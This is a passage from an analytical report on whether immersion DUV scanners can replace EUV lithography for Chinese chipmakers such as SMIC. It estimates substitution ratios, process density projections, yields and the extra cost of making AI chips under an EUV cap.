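It is less certain that Chinese companies can do the same. Ahmad and Wagner found ordinary phone memory from CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, in some of Huawei's Mate 80 phones, in a package dated November 2025. It was about as dense as the generation before the Samsung memory in their other phones, and Samsung has shipped that memory in volume since 2022. CXMT has no EUV scanners, yet it is evidently only a few years behind in printing memory cells. To make high-bandwidth memory, it must also run thousands of vertical connections through each chip and stack many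 chips without a fault. These steps are hard, but they have little to do with scanners, so a cap on EUV would not make them much harder.

### Stacking instead of shrinking

Huawei's newest processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, gains density without a finer process. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that it consists of two chips bonded face to face, the main one made on N+3 and the other on the older N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. Li (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* that Huawei claims 55% more transistors per mm² "at the same process node".

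In its density claim, Huawei counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) gives the two chips identical dimensions, about 121 mm² each. If two layers hold 1.55 times as many transistors as one did, the average layer has become about a fifth less dense. Huawei's baseline is also generous. It credits the Kirin 9030 Pro with 155 million transistors per mm², while Ahmad and Wagner calculated 113.4 million. They estimate that by Huawei's method AMD's MI450X, an AI accelerator made on TSMC's 2nm and 3nm processes, would reach 460 million, compared with Huawei's 2031 target of 295 million.

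Stacking shortens the wires inside the chip, and Huawei reports that the processor's AI unit uses 66% less power at equal performance. But SMIC has to print nearly twice as much silicon for each finished processor, so stacking can get better chips out of old scanners only if SMIC has scanner time to spare.

### Beyond N+3

Ahmad and Wagner also project SMIC's next two processes, which they call N+4 and N+5. The area of a logic cell is its height multiplied by a whole number of gate pitches (the gate pitch is the distance from one transistor gate to the next). If the cells keep the same layout, density depends only on those two lengths, and all of Ahmad and Wagner's figures fit one formula:

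*millions of transistors per mm² ≈ 1,473,000 ÷ (cell height × gate pitch, both in nm)*

The N+2 density in the table comes from this formula, and the N+2 gate pitch comes from the reported 9.5% reduction between N+2 and N+3.

| Process | Cell height | Gate pitch | Million transistors per mm² | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 252 nm | 63 nm | about 93 | on sale since 2023 |
| SMIC N+3 | 228 nm | 57 nm | 113.4 | on sale since 2025 |
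| SMIC N+4 | 198 nm | 54 nm | 137.8 | projected |
| SMIC N+5 | 170 nm | 53 nm | 163.6 | projected |

N+4 would match TSMC's N5. To make its cells as short as N5's, SMIC would have to remove one of the five wires that run through each cell on metal 0 and narrow the gap between the two types of transistor. Metal 2's pitch would then have to shrink from 40 nm to about 35 nm, which is too tight for double patterning and would require quadruple patterning (SAQP). Metal 1 would also need SAQP, unless SMIC relaxed its pitch to 54 nm and accepted less flexible wiring. The number of metal layers that need SAQP would rise from one to two or three. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible, but expect the combination to be harder and take longer than the step from N+2 to N+3. Intel's 10nm process is an encouraging precedent for SMIC because it had the same 54 nm gate pitch and a 36 nm metal layer,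 but it also shows how long such a process can take to get working.

For N+5, SMIC would move the power wiring to the back of the wafer, as Intel has done on 18A. It would have to thin the wafer almost down to the transistors and then align new patterns from the back. Moving the wiring would allow some of the pitches on the front to be looser. Much of the added difficulty would be in bonding, thinning and etching, which a limit on scanners would not restrict. The result would be about as dense as the faster, less dense version of 18A, but much more expensive to make. After that, SMIC could gain little by shrinking the gate pitch, because even fabs with EUV have found about 48 nm to be the practical limit.

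These projections deserve some caution because an earlier one was partly wrong. In 2023 Patel and colleagues, including Ahmad, expected N+3 to be a true 5nm process with more than 130 million transistors per mm², arriving in 2025 or 2026. The date was right, but the density fell at least 13% short. Their current forecast for N+4 is close to their earlier one for N+3. Jones and James also thought that DUV could reach 5nm and perhaps 3nm, at a high cost, and the geometry of SAQP supports this. But they were all describing chips that no one had made.

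The evidence that immersion DUV can substitute for EUV is solid down to SMIC's N+3 process, which falls between TSMC's 7nm and 5nm. Substitution also no longer depends on one company's skill. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, at the government's direction. At 5nm-class density, the case for substitution rests on forecasts, and at 3nm it rests on little more than a calculation about pitch. For large AI processors, the clearest proof is still the A100, a chip from 2020. A cap on EUV alone could not stop a competent chipmaker from producing A100s, though it might well keep one from matching the MI450X.

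## How many immersion scanners replace one EUV scanner?

On the finest layers of a 7nm-class chip, about two immersion scanners can replace one EUV scanner. At 5nm-class density, the number is probably closer to three. Published figures vary much more than this, mostly because they measure different things.

### The ratio for one layer

For a single layer, the substitution ratio depends on how many times an immersion scanner has to print it and on how fast the two machines work:

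*substitution ratio = immersion exposures per EUV exposure × (EUV wafers per hour × EUV uptime) ÷ (immersion wafers per hour × immersion uptime)*

Uptime is the share of time a machine is ready to print. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* lists the NXE:3800E, the company's newest standard EUV scanner, at 220 wafers an hour at full specification, below the 230 in some trade reports. ASML's product page *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* lists that immersion scanner at 330 wafers an hour.

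EUV scanners are slower mainly because they lose so much light. According to *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law* (Photonics Spectra, 2018), by three ASML engineers, the light bounces off about a dozen surfaces that each reflect less than 70% of it, so less than 2% can reach the wafer.

If both machines have the same uptime, an NXE:3800E compares with three speeds of immersion scanner as follows.

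| Immersion scanner | Wafers an hour | Ratio at two exposures | Three exposures | Four exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1980Fi | 330 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i | 295 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| NXT:1980Di | 275 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The speed of the NXT:2050i comes from ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i*, that of the NXT:2100i from Tom's Hardware, and that of the NXT:1980Di from *NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes* (de Graaf, Weichselbaum and colleagues, 2016). De Graaf and colleagues explain that ASML raised the NXT:1980Di's speed from 250 to 275 wafers an hour because multipatterning requires more immersion exposures, so ASML was already designing scanners for multipatterning a decade ago.

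ASML sells the fastest immersion scanner, the NXT:1980Fi, for "mid-critical" layers, those just above the most sensitive transistor layers. A fab that used the slower, more accurate models for its finest patterns would need about a tenth more machines. Replacing an older EUV scanner takes fewer immersion scanners. If the table used the NXE:3600D, which prints 160 wafers an hour, its top row would read 1.0, 1.5 and 1.9.

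Uptime now has little effect on the replacement ratio. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* puts that scanner's uptime above 97%. In 2022 SemiWiki reported ASML's figures as about 95% for DUV machines, 93% for the NXE:3600D, and slightly under 90% for all EUV scanners. At 93% for EUV and 97% for immersion, the ratio for three exposures on an NXT:1980Fi falls from 2.0 to 1.9. The gap was wider in 2019, when the average EUV scanner was up about 75% of the time, or 85% if its owner put off upgrades, according to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*.

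### Rated speed and real output

These speeds are ratings, and real output depends on how a fab uses the machine. *EUV Industrialization*, a 2023 ASML presentation by Maas, Lercel and colleagues, defines the EUV rating for a wafer with 96 full-size exposure fields and a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. The dose is the light energy that the film on the wafer receives. Fabs may choose a higher dose to reduce random variation in the printed lines, but the scanner then spends longer on each wafer.

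Immersion ratings have the same weakness. Patel and colleagues thought ASML's rating of 330 wafers an hour was based on a low dose, and used 165 in their own estimate for SMIC. The lower figure may be prudent for estimating SMIC's output, but it would distort the substitution ratio unless the EUV figure were also reduced. Using 165 for immersion while keeping 220 for EUV doubles the ratio for three exposures from 2.0 to 4.0.

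A scanner that is ready to print may still be idle because it has no wafers to expose. The best weekly average that Maas and colleagues report for an NXE:3600D is just over 2,900 wafers a day, about three-quarters of its rated speed. Most machines exposed far fewer wafers. According to SemiWiki, ASML had shipped 136 EUV scanners by early 2022, and they had exposed about 70 million wafers. A year later, Maas and colleagues put the totals at 190 scanners and 124 million wafers. The average scanner therefore exposed about 900 wafers a day over that year, or 38 an hour, although the count includes some scanners that customers were still installing or used only for research.

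Figures for real immersion output are harder to find. In a 2020 thread on the SemiWiki forum, *Revisiting how many EUV wafers per day*, Chen gave a figure of 4,000 to 6,000 wafers a day without naming a source. For EUV he estimated 1,000 to 1,500, based partly on ASML's rule that a fab needs one EUV scanner per EUV layer for every 45,000 wafer starts a month. On these figures, an immersion scanner in 2020 could make about four exposures in the time an EUV scanner took to make one. Against the best NXE:3600D of 2022, it could make only 1.4 to 2.1.

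Under a cap, EUV scanners would be scarce and their owners would try to keep them busy. The rated speed would then be a better guide than the 2022 average to how much each extra EUV scanner would produce, and so to how many immersion scanners could replace it.

The ratio will probably rise as EUV scanners improve. *Present and Future of EUV lithography* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) reports that ASML has reached a light-source power of 1,000 watts, four times the 2018 level. If EUV scanners reach the 400 wafers an hour that ASML plans for the 2030s and immersion scanners stay at 330, the ratio will be 3.6 for a layer that needs three immersion exposures. A given number of immersion scanners would then replace fewer EUV scanners, but the leak would not shrink, because they could still process as many wafers as before.

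### Counting the masks on a whole wafer

The number of immersion exposures per EUV exposure differs from layer to layer, so a fleet-wide ratio needs an average. Mask counts can supply one, since each mask normally means one exposure. If a chipmaker moves a process from EUV to immersion, the average is:

*immersion exposures per EUV exposure = 1 + (masks without EUV − masks with EUV) ÷ EUV masks*

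The 1 is there because the first immersion exposure merely takes the place of the EUV exposure and leaves the total unchanged.

Chipmakers seldom publish mask counts, so the most useful comparison for a single process is an outsider's estimate. Chen estimated that Samsung's 7nm process, with nine EUV layers, needed 63 masks and would have needed 90 without EUV. By his figures, EUV eliminated 27 masks, or three per EUV layer, so each EUV exposure replaced four immersion exposures.

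The estimate is weakly supported. Chen inferred the nine layers from rough figures for Samsung's scanners and planned output, and another forum member thought the output figure was several times too high. But the total is plausible. The ASML engineers wrote in Photonics Spectra that a leading-edge multipatterning process needs "up to twice as many" exposures in total as one with EUV, and Chen's counts imply 1.4 times as many. ASML sells EUV scanners, so its engineers may have had a reason to give a high figure.

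### Why published figures differ

The same mask counts can produce very different ratios. The results below use Chen's estimate with scanners that print 220 and 330 wafers an hour. They assume that the scanners have equal uptime and that immersion scanners print all 54 masks that don't use EUV.

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Total scanner hours per wafer without EUV, compared with the EUV process | 1.3 times |
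| Immersion scanner hours per wafer without EUV, compared with the EUV process | 1.7 times |
| Additional immersion scanners for each EUV scanner removed | 2.7 |
| Additional immersion scanners for each EUV scanner removed, for the same number of working chips at half the yield | 9.3 |

The first figure is low because most of the work is the same in both processes. Replacing EUV on nine layers leaves the other 54 masks unchanged.

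The third figure is the substitution ratio. A fab with EUV already has immersion scanners for its ordinary layers, so only the additional ones count as replacements. A new fab without EUV would need immersion scanners for the ordinary layers as well. In this example, each wafer would need 90 immersion exposures, of which only 36 replace EUV. An estimate of what a country could make in new fabs therefore has to account for the scanners needed for the other 54.

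The last figure, which measures output in working chips, is more than three times the substitution ratio, although the yield has only halved. This is because the fab has to start twice as many wafers, and each one needs all of its ordinary layers too. Two wafers take 180 immersion exposures. Subtracting the 54 that the EUV process would have used leaves 126 to replace nine EUV exposures, or 14 for each. A similar adjustment would apply if the chips worked but were slower. Combining yield and performance with the ratio makes sense for comparing two countries' output, but the combined figure doesn't show whether the shortage is in scanners or in working chips.

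### The American Enterprise Institute's estimate

The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese fabs use 1.5 to 2 times as many immersion scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with its best EUV machines. It assumes that an immersion scanner has to print each critical layer of a 7nm chip two to four times. It does not show how it derives the estimate from this assumption, and its wording does not make clear which hours it compares.

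The published range of 1.5 to 2.0 fits well with one reading, in which the institute's 80 or so lithography steps include 12 critical layers and 68 ordinary ones, and immersion scanners print 50 of the ordinary layers while older dry scanners print the rest. With EUV printing the critical layers, a wafer would need 50 immersion exposures. Without EUV, it would need 74 if each critical layer took two exposures and 98 if each took four, which is 1.5 to 2.0 times as many.

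On this reading, the estimate compares one fab's immersion hours with another's, so it measures the extra load on the immersion fleet but not how much EUV capacity that load replaces. Because each critical layer needs two to four exposures, the same assumptions give a substitution ratio of 1.3 to 2.7 immersion scanners per EUV scanner. Misreading "one and a half to two" as that ratio would give a figure within the right range, but partly by coincidence.

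The institute's figure for scanner capacity is a theoretical maximum. It is based on each machine making 2.4 million passes a year, or 275 wafers an hour for every hour of the year.

### The 15-scanner calculation

Patel and colleagues instead started with a number of scanners and estimated how many wafers they could process. They had heard that SMIC's first 7nm fab would have 15 advanced immersion scanners by mid-2024. They assumed 165 exposures an hour and 60 layers per wafer, and concluded that SMIC could easily reach 30,000 wafers a month.

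An average month has 730 hours, so the sum is:

*15 scanners × 165 exposures an hour × 730 hours ÷ 60 exposures per wafer ≈ 30,100 wafers a month*

This calculation assumes no downtime. At 95% uptime the result falls slightly, to 28,600. The number of exposures matters more. Patel and colleagues refer to more than 60 "layers of lithography", about 40 of them critical, and treat each layer as a single exposure. If 60 is the number of layers rather than exposures, some layers need several exposures, so the total number of exposures is higher. The table varies the other assumptions and keeps uptime at 95%.

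| Exposures per wafer on these scanners | Exposures an hour | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| 40, with older machines printing the other layers | 165 | 42,900 |
| 60 | 165 | 28,600 |
| 80 | 165 | 21,500 |
| 90, Chen's estimate for 7nm without EUV | 165 | 19,100 |
| 90 | 275 | 31,800 |

The original answer of 30,000 wafers a month is reasonable, because it assumes a pessimistic scanner speed, which offsets what may be too few exposures. At 165 wafers an hour, a scanner prints just under 4,000 a day, the bottom of Chen's range for real immersion output. The fab's capacity is rumoured in China to be 50,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues thought this might be possible with 50 layers on the advanced scanners and a lower dose. Each scanner would have to make 240 exposures an hour at 95% uptime, which is below its rated speed but leaves little room for problems.

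The calculation doesn't give a substitution ratio by itself because it has no EUV fab for comparison, but Chen's counts can provide the missing comparison. If 36 of the 90 exposures replace EUV, then six of the 15 scanners are replacing EUV. At 2.7 immersion scanners for each EUV scanner, those six replace just over two EUV scanners.

A 7nm-class fab that makes 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month with immersion scanners may be replacing only two or three EUV scanners. This is a problem for a cap on the number of machines, because two or three scanners, a small share of the 48 that ASML shipped in 2025, could make the difference between having a fab of this size and not having one.

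### What changes at 5nm and 3nm

Finer processes raise the demand for immersion scanners because a chip has more layers that are too fine for a single immersion exposure, and the finest of those layers each need more exposures.

SMIC's N+3 process shows the second effect. Its lowest metal layer has a pitch of 32.5 nm and may need five exposures, one for the lines and four for cut masks. The next three metal layers, at 38 to 44 nm, need about three exposures each. That makes up to 14 immersion exposures for four layers, or 3.5 per layer. TSMC's N7 has no metal pitch below 40 nm, so three exposures should be enough for each of its fine metal layers.

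A true 5nm-class process would need more immersion exposures to replace EUV. TSMC's N5 uses EUV for up to 14 layers, compared with four for N7+, and its tightest metal layers would each take up to five immersion exposures.

This trend may not continue at 3nm, because EUV scanners also begin to need extra exposures. SemiWiki put the number of EUV layers at about 20 for 3nm and reported that some were starting to require two EUV exposures. The tightest 5nm pitches are already below the 34 nm at which SemiWiki expects EUV to need two exposures. If a 3nm metal layer takes five exposures on an immersion scanner and two on an EUV scanner, each EUV exposure replaces only 2.5 immersion exposures, fewer than for a 5nm layer that EUV can print in one exposure.

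The total number of immersion exposures needed still grows, because there are more EUV exposures to replace. ASML forecast an average of 19 to 21 EUV exposures per advanced logic wafer in 2025 and 25 to 30 in 2030 (Harchandani, 2024, *End Markets, Wafer Demand and Lithography Spending*). ASML counts processes at 7nm and below as advanced, so the average covers several generations. Replacing 20 EUV exposures would take 50 immersion exposures at 2.5 each, or 100 at five each, and 100 is more than Chen estimated for all layers of a 7nm chip combined.

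ASML's newest EUV scanners, its "high-NA" machines, also complicate the count. Their numerical aperture is 0.55 instead of 0.33, so they can print in one exposure some patterns that a standard EUV scanner has to split across exposures. In ASML's forecast, Harchandani counted one high-NA exposure as two standard ones, but the machines are slower. ASML rates the EXE:5200B at 175 wafers an hour, while van Gerven (2026), in *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*, reported 135 in acceptance tests and an uptime of 84% in July. On those figures, one high-NA scanner can replace 1.1 to 1.4 standard EUV scanners on the layers that suit it. That ratio will rise if ASML reaches its uptime target of 90% by the end of 2026. A cap based on total output would have to weight these machines, and its substitution ratio would have to use the same unit.

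### Equipment that the ratio leaves out

A fab needs other equipment to use spare immersion scanners in place of EUV. Chen estimates that a 7nm wafer made without EUV goes through the cycle of coating, exposure, development and etching 27 more times than one made with EUV. At 30,000 wafers a month, that is 810,000 additional cycles each month.

When a fab uses spacers, the ratio leaves out even more, because deposition and etching machines, rather than scanners, do much of the extra work.

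Using more exposures also requires more measurement. When one layer takes four exposures, the fab has to line up all four with each other and with the layers beneath. ASML sells machines that measure this alignment, called overlay, before and after etching and use the results to correct the scanner.

The need for accuracy also makes the scanners less interchangeable. ASML specifies a maximum overlay error for the NXT:1980Di of 1.6 nm when the same machine prints both patterns with the wafer on the same stage, but 2.5 nm when different machines print them. For the layers that need the most accurate alignment, a fab may therefore want to send each wafer back to the scanner that printed it first. Some wafers will then wait for a busy scanner while another is idle, which lowers the fleet's output.

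Patel and colleagues reported that most deposition, etching and measurement equipment for 7nm, and even 5nm, could plausibly be meant for 28nm. As with immersion scanners, a company could buy this equipment for ordinary chips and later move it to advanced production. But the company would need enough of every type to reach the output that the substitution ratio implies.

### A range for each generation

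In the estimates below, a standard EUV scanner processes 220 wafers an hour with 93% uptime, and an immersion scanner processes 275 to 330 with 97% uptime. One EUV scanner therefore makes as many exposures as 0.64 to 0.77 immersion scanners. Multiplying that figure by the number of immersion exposures needed to replace one EUV exposure gives the number of immersion scanners needed to replace one EUV scanner.

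| Process | EUV exposures per wafer | Immersion exposures per EUV exposure | Substitution ratio | Best single estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7nm-class | 4–9 | 1.5–4 | 1.0–3.1 | about 2 |
| 5nm-class | 10–15 | 2.5–5 | 1.6–3.8 | about 3 |
| 3nm-class | about 20 | 2.5–6 | 1.6–4.6 | none |

The low ends assume that an EUV scanner needs a second exposure for its cuts, as SemiWiki argues it does even at a 40 nm pitch. Three immersion exposures then replace two EUV exposures on a 7nm metal layer. The high end for 7nm is Chen's estimate for Samsung. Three immersion exposures per EUV exposure is a reasonable middle value, since each fine metal layer of a 7nm process needs three immersion exposures, or one EUV exposure if EUV can print the layer without a second.

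The best estimate for 5nm uses an average of four immersion exposures per EUV exposure, somewhat above the 3.5 for the wiring of N+3. The choice of four is a judgement. TechInsights sells the full mask count for N+3, which could raise the low end of the range. For 3nm there is no good basis for choosing a value. The high end is based on the six masks that researchers considered for one 5nm-class layer, and on the assumption that EUV could print the same layer in a single exposure, which would not be true of most layers.

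Anyone designing a cap should plan for the low end of these ranges, because a lower ratio means that each immersion scanner replaces more EUV capacity. If the designers assumed a ratio of three and the true ratio was 1.5, they would count only half the EUV capacity that immersion scanners could replace.

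## How much do yield and cost suffer?

Extra exposures take scanner time. They also cost money, and each one can add faults that ruin a chip. Both effects appear in the cost of a chip that works:

*cost per working chip = cost per wafer ÷ (chips per wafer × yield)*

Making a 5nm wafer without EUV probably raises its cost by about a fifth. The effect on yield can be much larger, especially for big AI chips, but it is less certain because almost every published yield figure for SMIC comes from unnamed people or analysts' estimates.

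### The cost of a wafer

In 2023 Patel and colleagues estimated that a 5nm process without EUV would spend 55–60% more on lithography. Lithography accounts for only about 30% of the cost of processing a 5nm wafer, so the total rises much less:

*30% × 55% = 16.5%, and 30% × 60% = 18%*

They gave the result as about 20%. It would be almost exactly 20% if lithography's share were 35%, the figure *EUV Requirements Halved?* (Patel, Cozma and Ahmad, 2023) gave for 3nm.

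This calculation holds the other 70% of the cost constant, which is optimistic because extra exposures also add work for a fab's other machines. If those other costs rose by 10%, the wafer would cost 24–25% more.

Chen, writing on SemiWiki in the same year, reached a result more favourable to immersion. He used cost estimates for each patterning method from a 2021 EUV workshop. By these estimates, two immersion exposures cost much less than one EUV exposure, and four immersion exposures cost less than two EUV exposures. Two immersion exposures also use half as much electricity as one EUV exposure, and four use just under 85% as much.

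The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Chen compared single layers, and for 5nm and 3nm he assumed that EUV also needs two exposures. But Patel, Cozma and Ahmad mention only one step in TSMC's 5nm process that needs two. On most of that process's EUV layers, about four immersion exposures would replace a single EUV exposure, and Chen's figures don't rule out that the four would cost more.

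Scanner prices also suggest that the cost penalty for wafers is probably small or absent at 7nm and begins to matter at 5nm. An EUV scanner cost nearly $170 million in 2023, and an immersion scanner costs roughly $55–80 million. At 7nm, about two immersion scanners replace one EUV scanner and cost slightly less, at $110–160 million. At 5nm, it takes about three, which cost $165–240 million.

### How defects become lost chips

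Defect density is the average number of chip-killing faults per square centimetre of wafer. If faults land at random, the average number on a chip is its area multiplied by the defect density, and the chance that a chip has none is:

*yield = exp(−area × defect density)*

In 2023 Patel and colleagues reported a claim from contacts in China, which they called hearsay, that SMIC's N+2 process had a defect density of about 0.14 per cm². They put TSMC's N5 and N6 at about half that, or 0.07. The table applies both figures to a phone processor of 1.4 cm², the size of Huawei's Kirin 9030, and to an AI chip of 8 cm², slightly smaller than NVIDIA's A100.

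| Chip | Yield at 0.14 | Yield at 0.07 | Extra cost per working chip at 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor, 1.4 cm² | 82% | 91% | 10% |
| AI chip, 8 cm² | 33% | 57% | 75% |

Yield falls and cost rises more for large chips because a single fault wastes more silicon. A wafer has an area of 707 cm², so at 0.14 faults per cm² it has about 99 faults. It has room for about 450 phone processors, most of which will have no faults. It has room for only about 65 AI chips, of which about 21 will have no faults. If the wafer also costs 20% more, a working phone processor costs 32% more than TSMC's, and a working AI chip costs 110% more.

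Only part of this handicap comes from immersion. Chen estimates that Samsung's 7nm process would need 90 masks without EUV, compared with 63 with it. If every exposure adds the same number of faults, the defect density rises by 43%, from 0.07 to 0.10, and the AI chip's yield falls from 57% to 45%. The rest of the gap would come from SMIC's shorter experience and its equipment. TSMC reached very high yields on N7 with immersion alone, so under a cap it would probably lose less yield than SMIC has.

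### Selling imperfect chips

An AI chip consists largely of identical processing blocks, so its maker can switch off a faulty block and still sell the chip. NVIDIA designed the A100 with 128 of these blocks and sells it with 108 switched on. A fault in one block therefore rarely ruins the chip.

Suppose faults are fatal only in the 30% of an AI chip that has no spare parts. This share is an assumption, but it shows how much the practice can help:

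| Defects per cm² | Phone processor | AI chip, no faults allowed | AI chip, faulty cores switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 91% | 57% | 85% |
| 0.14 | 82% | 33% | 71% |
| 0.30 | 66% | 9% | 49% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 2% | 30% |

At 0.14, the extra cost per sellable AI chip falls from 75% to 18%. In exchange, the maker gives up some computing power on every chip. On the A100, it gives up about 16% of the blocks.

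Huawei also divides its largest processors. Production estimates from SemiAnalysis imply that Huawei's Ascend 910C AI processor contains two separate chips, while the 910B contains one. If a designer splits an 8 cm² chip into two 4 cm² chips, each half has a yield of 57% at 0.14 defects per cm². If the halves are tested before they are joined, a working pair uses 14 cm² of wafer instead of 25 cm², although joining them adds cost and can fail.

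The formula also somewhat underestimates the yield of large chips because real faults tend to cluster, so several may land on one chip and miss its neighbours. A common formula that allows for moderate clustering gives yields of 41% and 61% for the AI chip, instead of 33% and 57%.

The formula is too optimistic in another respect, because a chip with no faults may still run too slowly or use too much power, and defect density doesn't count these failures. Patel and colleagues considered them the more important unknown at SMIC. A chipmaker with this problem can relax its tests, but then phones of the same model perform differently. Qualcomm's 2022 flagship processor, which Samsung made, varied by more than 10% between devices. Patel and colleagues found little variation in Chinese owners' reports on Huawei's phone and took this as evidence of good yield, though nobody had tested many phones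 under the same conditions.

### What is known about SMIC's yields

The published figures run from below 20% to "good". Much of the spread comes from comparing different processes, chip sizes and years.

The most specific figures for phone chips come from Krish Sankar, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen. LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* quotes him alongside the consultant Sam Wang. For AI chips, the main source is a February 2025 Financial Times report that cites two people with knowledge of the matter. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) summarises that report. Asia Times quoted unnamed engineers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) and TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) each give a judgement without a number.

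| Date | Process and chip | Yield | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 7nm, phone chips | below 40% | Sankar, in LaPedus |
| September 2023 | N+2, phone chip | "good"; 0.14 defects per cm² | hearsay, in Patel and colleagues |
| February 2024 | 7nm; size not given | 50% | unnamed engineers, in Asia Times |
| February 2024 | 5nm; size not given | 30–40% | unnamed engineers, in Asia Times |
| Early 2024 | Ascend AI chips | 20% | Financial Times, in TrendForce |
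| February 2025 | Ascend AI chips | nearly 40% | Financial Times, in TrendForce |
| Mid-2025 | 7nm, phone chips | 60–70% | Sankar, in LaPedus |
| Mid-2025 | "5.5nm" pilot line | below 20% | Sankar, in LaPedus |
| Mid-2025 | 7nm-class, phone chip to large AI chip | 46% to 25% | Wang's model, in LaPedus |
| Mid-2025 | 5nm-class, phone chip to large AI chip | 36% to 15% | Wang's model, in LaPedus |
| September 2025 | 7nm-class, especially Ascend | "poor" | Patel and colleagues |
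| March 2026 | N+3, data-centre AI chips | "low", as a forecast | TechInsights |

The hearsay figure of 0.14 defects per cm² looks too low. It implies a yield of 82% on a 1.4 cm² chip in 2023, but Sankar put that year's yield below 40%. A 40% yield on a chip that size would mean about 0.65 defects per cm², nearly five times as many. Chips that failed speed or power tests could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Sankar's 60–70% yield for 2025 corresponds to 0.25–0.37 defects per cm².

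The reported Ascend yield of nearly 40% could be consistent with 0.30 defects per cm² if Huawei switches off faulty cores. At that density, the simple formula gives a yield of 9% for an 8 cm² chip, but switching off faulty cores raises it to roughly 49%. Wang's figures also fall much less with chip size than the formula predicts. A process that yields 46% on a 1.4 cm² chip would yield only about 1% on an 8 cm² one, so he must have allowed for defect clustering, switched-off cores or something similar. A defect density of about 0.3 per cm² is a reasonable guess for SMIC's 7nm processes in 2025, though it depends heavily on Sankar's estimate.

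Nobody appears to have published a measured yield for N+3. Sankar's figure of below 20% for a "5.5nm" pilot line probably refers to N+3, but it dates from before Huawei sold phones with N+3 chips. Wccftech reported a rumour of 60–70% for SMIC's 5nm process, which another tipster dismissed as made up. TechInsights believes N+3 is unsuitable for data-centre AI chips because those chips are so much larger than phone chips. If N+3 has a yield of 50% on a phone chip, which is only an assumption, the simple formula gives 2% for an 8 cm² AI chip, which would support TechInsights' view. Counting chips that work with their faulty cores switched off raises the yield to 30%, which a determined buyer might accept.

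### Where the 40–50% figure comes from

The American Enterprise Institute puts the cost of SMIC's 5nm process at 40–50% above TSMC's, citing only a March 2025 news item from the hardware site TechPowerUp. On the same day, TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) said SMIC's wafers could cost up to 50% more and credited Wccftech. Wccftech had taken the figure from a tipster who had seen data from Kiwoom Securities, a South Korean brokerage. In a press report copied to the SemiWiki forum, Kiwoom's analyst Park Yoo-ak expected the price to be 50% higher because of low yield.

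The oldest version of these figures is in a February 2024 Financial Times article, reposted by Today in the Markets as *China on cusp of next-generation chip production despite US curbs*. Three people close to Chinese chip companies told the newspaper that SMIC had to charge 40–50% more than TSMC for products from its 5nm and 7nm processes. The article also put SMIC's yield at less than one-third of TSMC's. Kiwoom's figures are so similar that they may come from this article.

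The original claim was therefore about prices, and it covered 7nm as well as 5nm. Wccftech's *SMIC’s 5nm Chip Prices Could Be Up To 50 Percent More Expensive* had already reported the price as a production cost. The two can differ, because a price may include profit or be lowered by a subsidy. SMIC was still preparing its 5nm lines in February 2024, so any 5nm price then was a quote for chips it had not yet made in volume.

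It is unclear whether "products" meant wafers or finished chips. If it meant wafers, a yield one-third of TSMC's would make each working chip 4.2 to 4.5 times as expensive as TSMC's. That would fit the view of the engineers in Asia Times, who thought 5nm chips made without EUV could cost several times as much. If it meant finished chips, SMIC was charging about 1.5 times TSMC's price for chips that took three times as many wafers, and could have made little or no profit. Either way, the 40–50% figure doesn't measure how much immersion adds to the cost of a wafer, so it shouldn't replace the estimate of about 20%.

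### Would the cost deter a state?

Low yields have influenced what SMIC makes. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues reported in 2025 that SMIC gave only a small share of its advanced capacity to Ascend chips, because small phone processors made better business sense.

Huawei kept making Ascend chips anyway, and the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the rise in yield to nearly 40% had made the line profitable for the first time. That profit may be poor evidence of what SMIC's chips cost to make, because Huawei had also obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend chips from TSMC, in breach of export controls, and relied on them in 2024 and 2025.

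Demand has grown since then. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes limited manufacturing capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design ability. SMIC's profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 123.4% higher than a year earlier, on record revenue of $3.19 billion (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). These results cover the whole company, which mostly makes ordinary chips, but they don't suggest that the advanced lines are ruining it financially.

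If an EUV cap made AI chips scarce, their price would rise, and making them with immersion DUV could become profitable. The higher cost of immersion would then deter private companies less as the cap tightened.

A government could also pay the difference. The table gives the cost of making a million working 8 cm² AI chips a year, assuming a wafer costs $10,000 with EUV (a round number chosen for illustration) and $12,000 without. It does not count chips with faulty cores.

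| Process | Defects per cm² | Working chips per wafer | Cost per working chip | Extra cost per year | Wafer starts per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 0.07 | 37 | $270 | none | 2,200 |
| Immersion | 0.14 | 21 | $570 | $0.3 billion | 3,900 |
| Immersion | 0.30 | 6 | $2,000 | $1.8 billion | 14,100 |
| Immersion | 0.50 | 1.2 | $10,100 | $9.8 billion | 70,000 |

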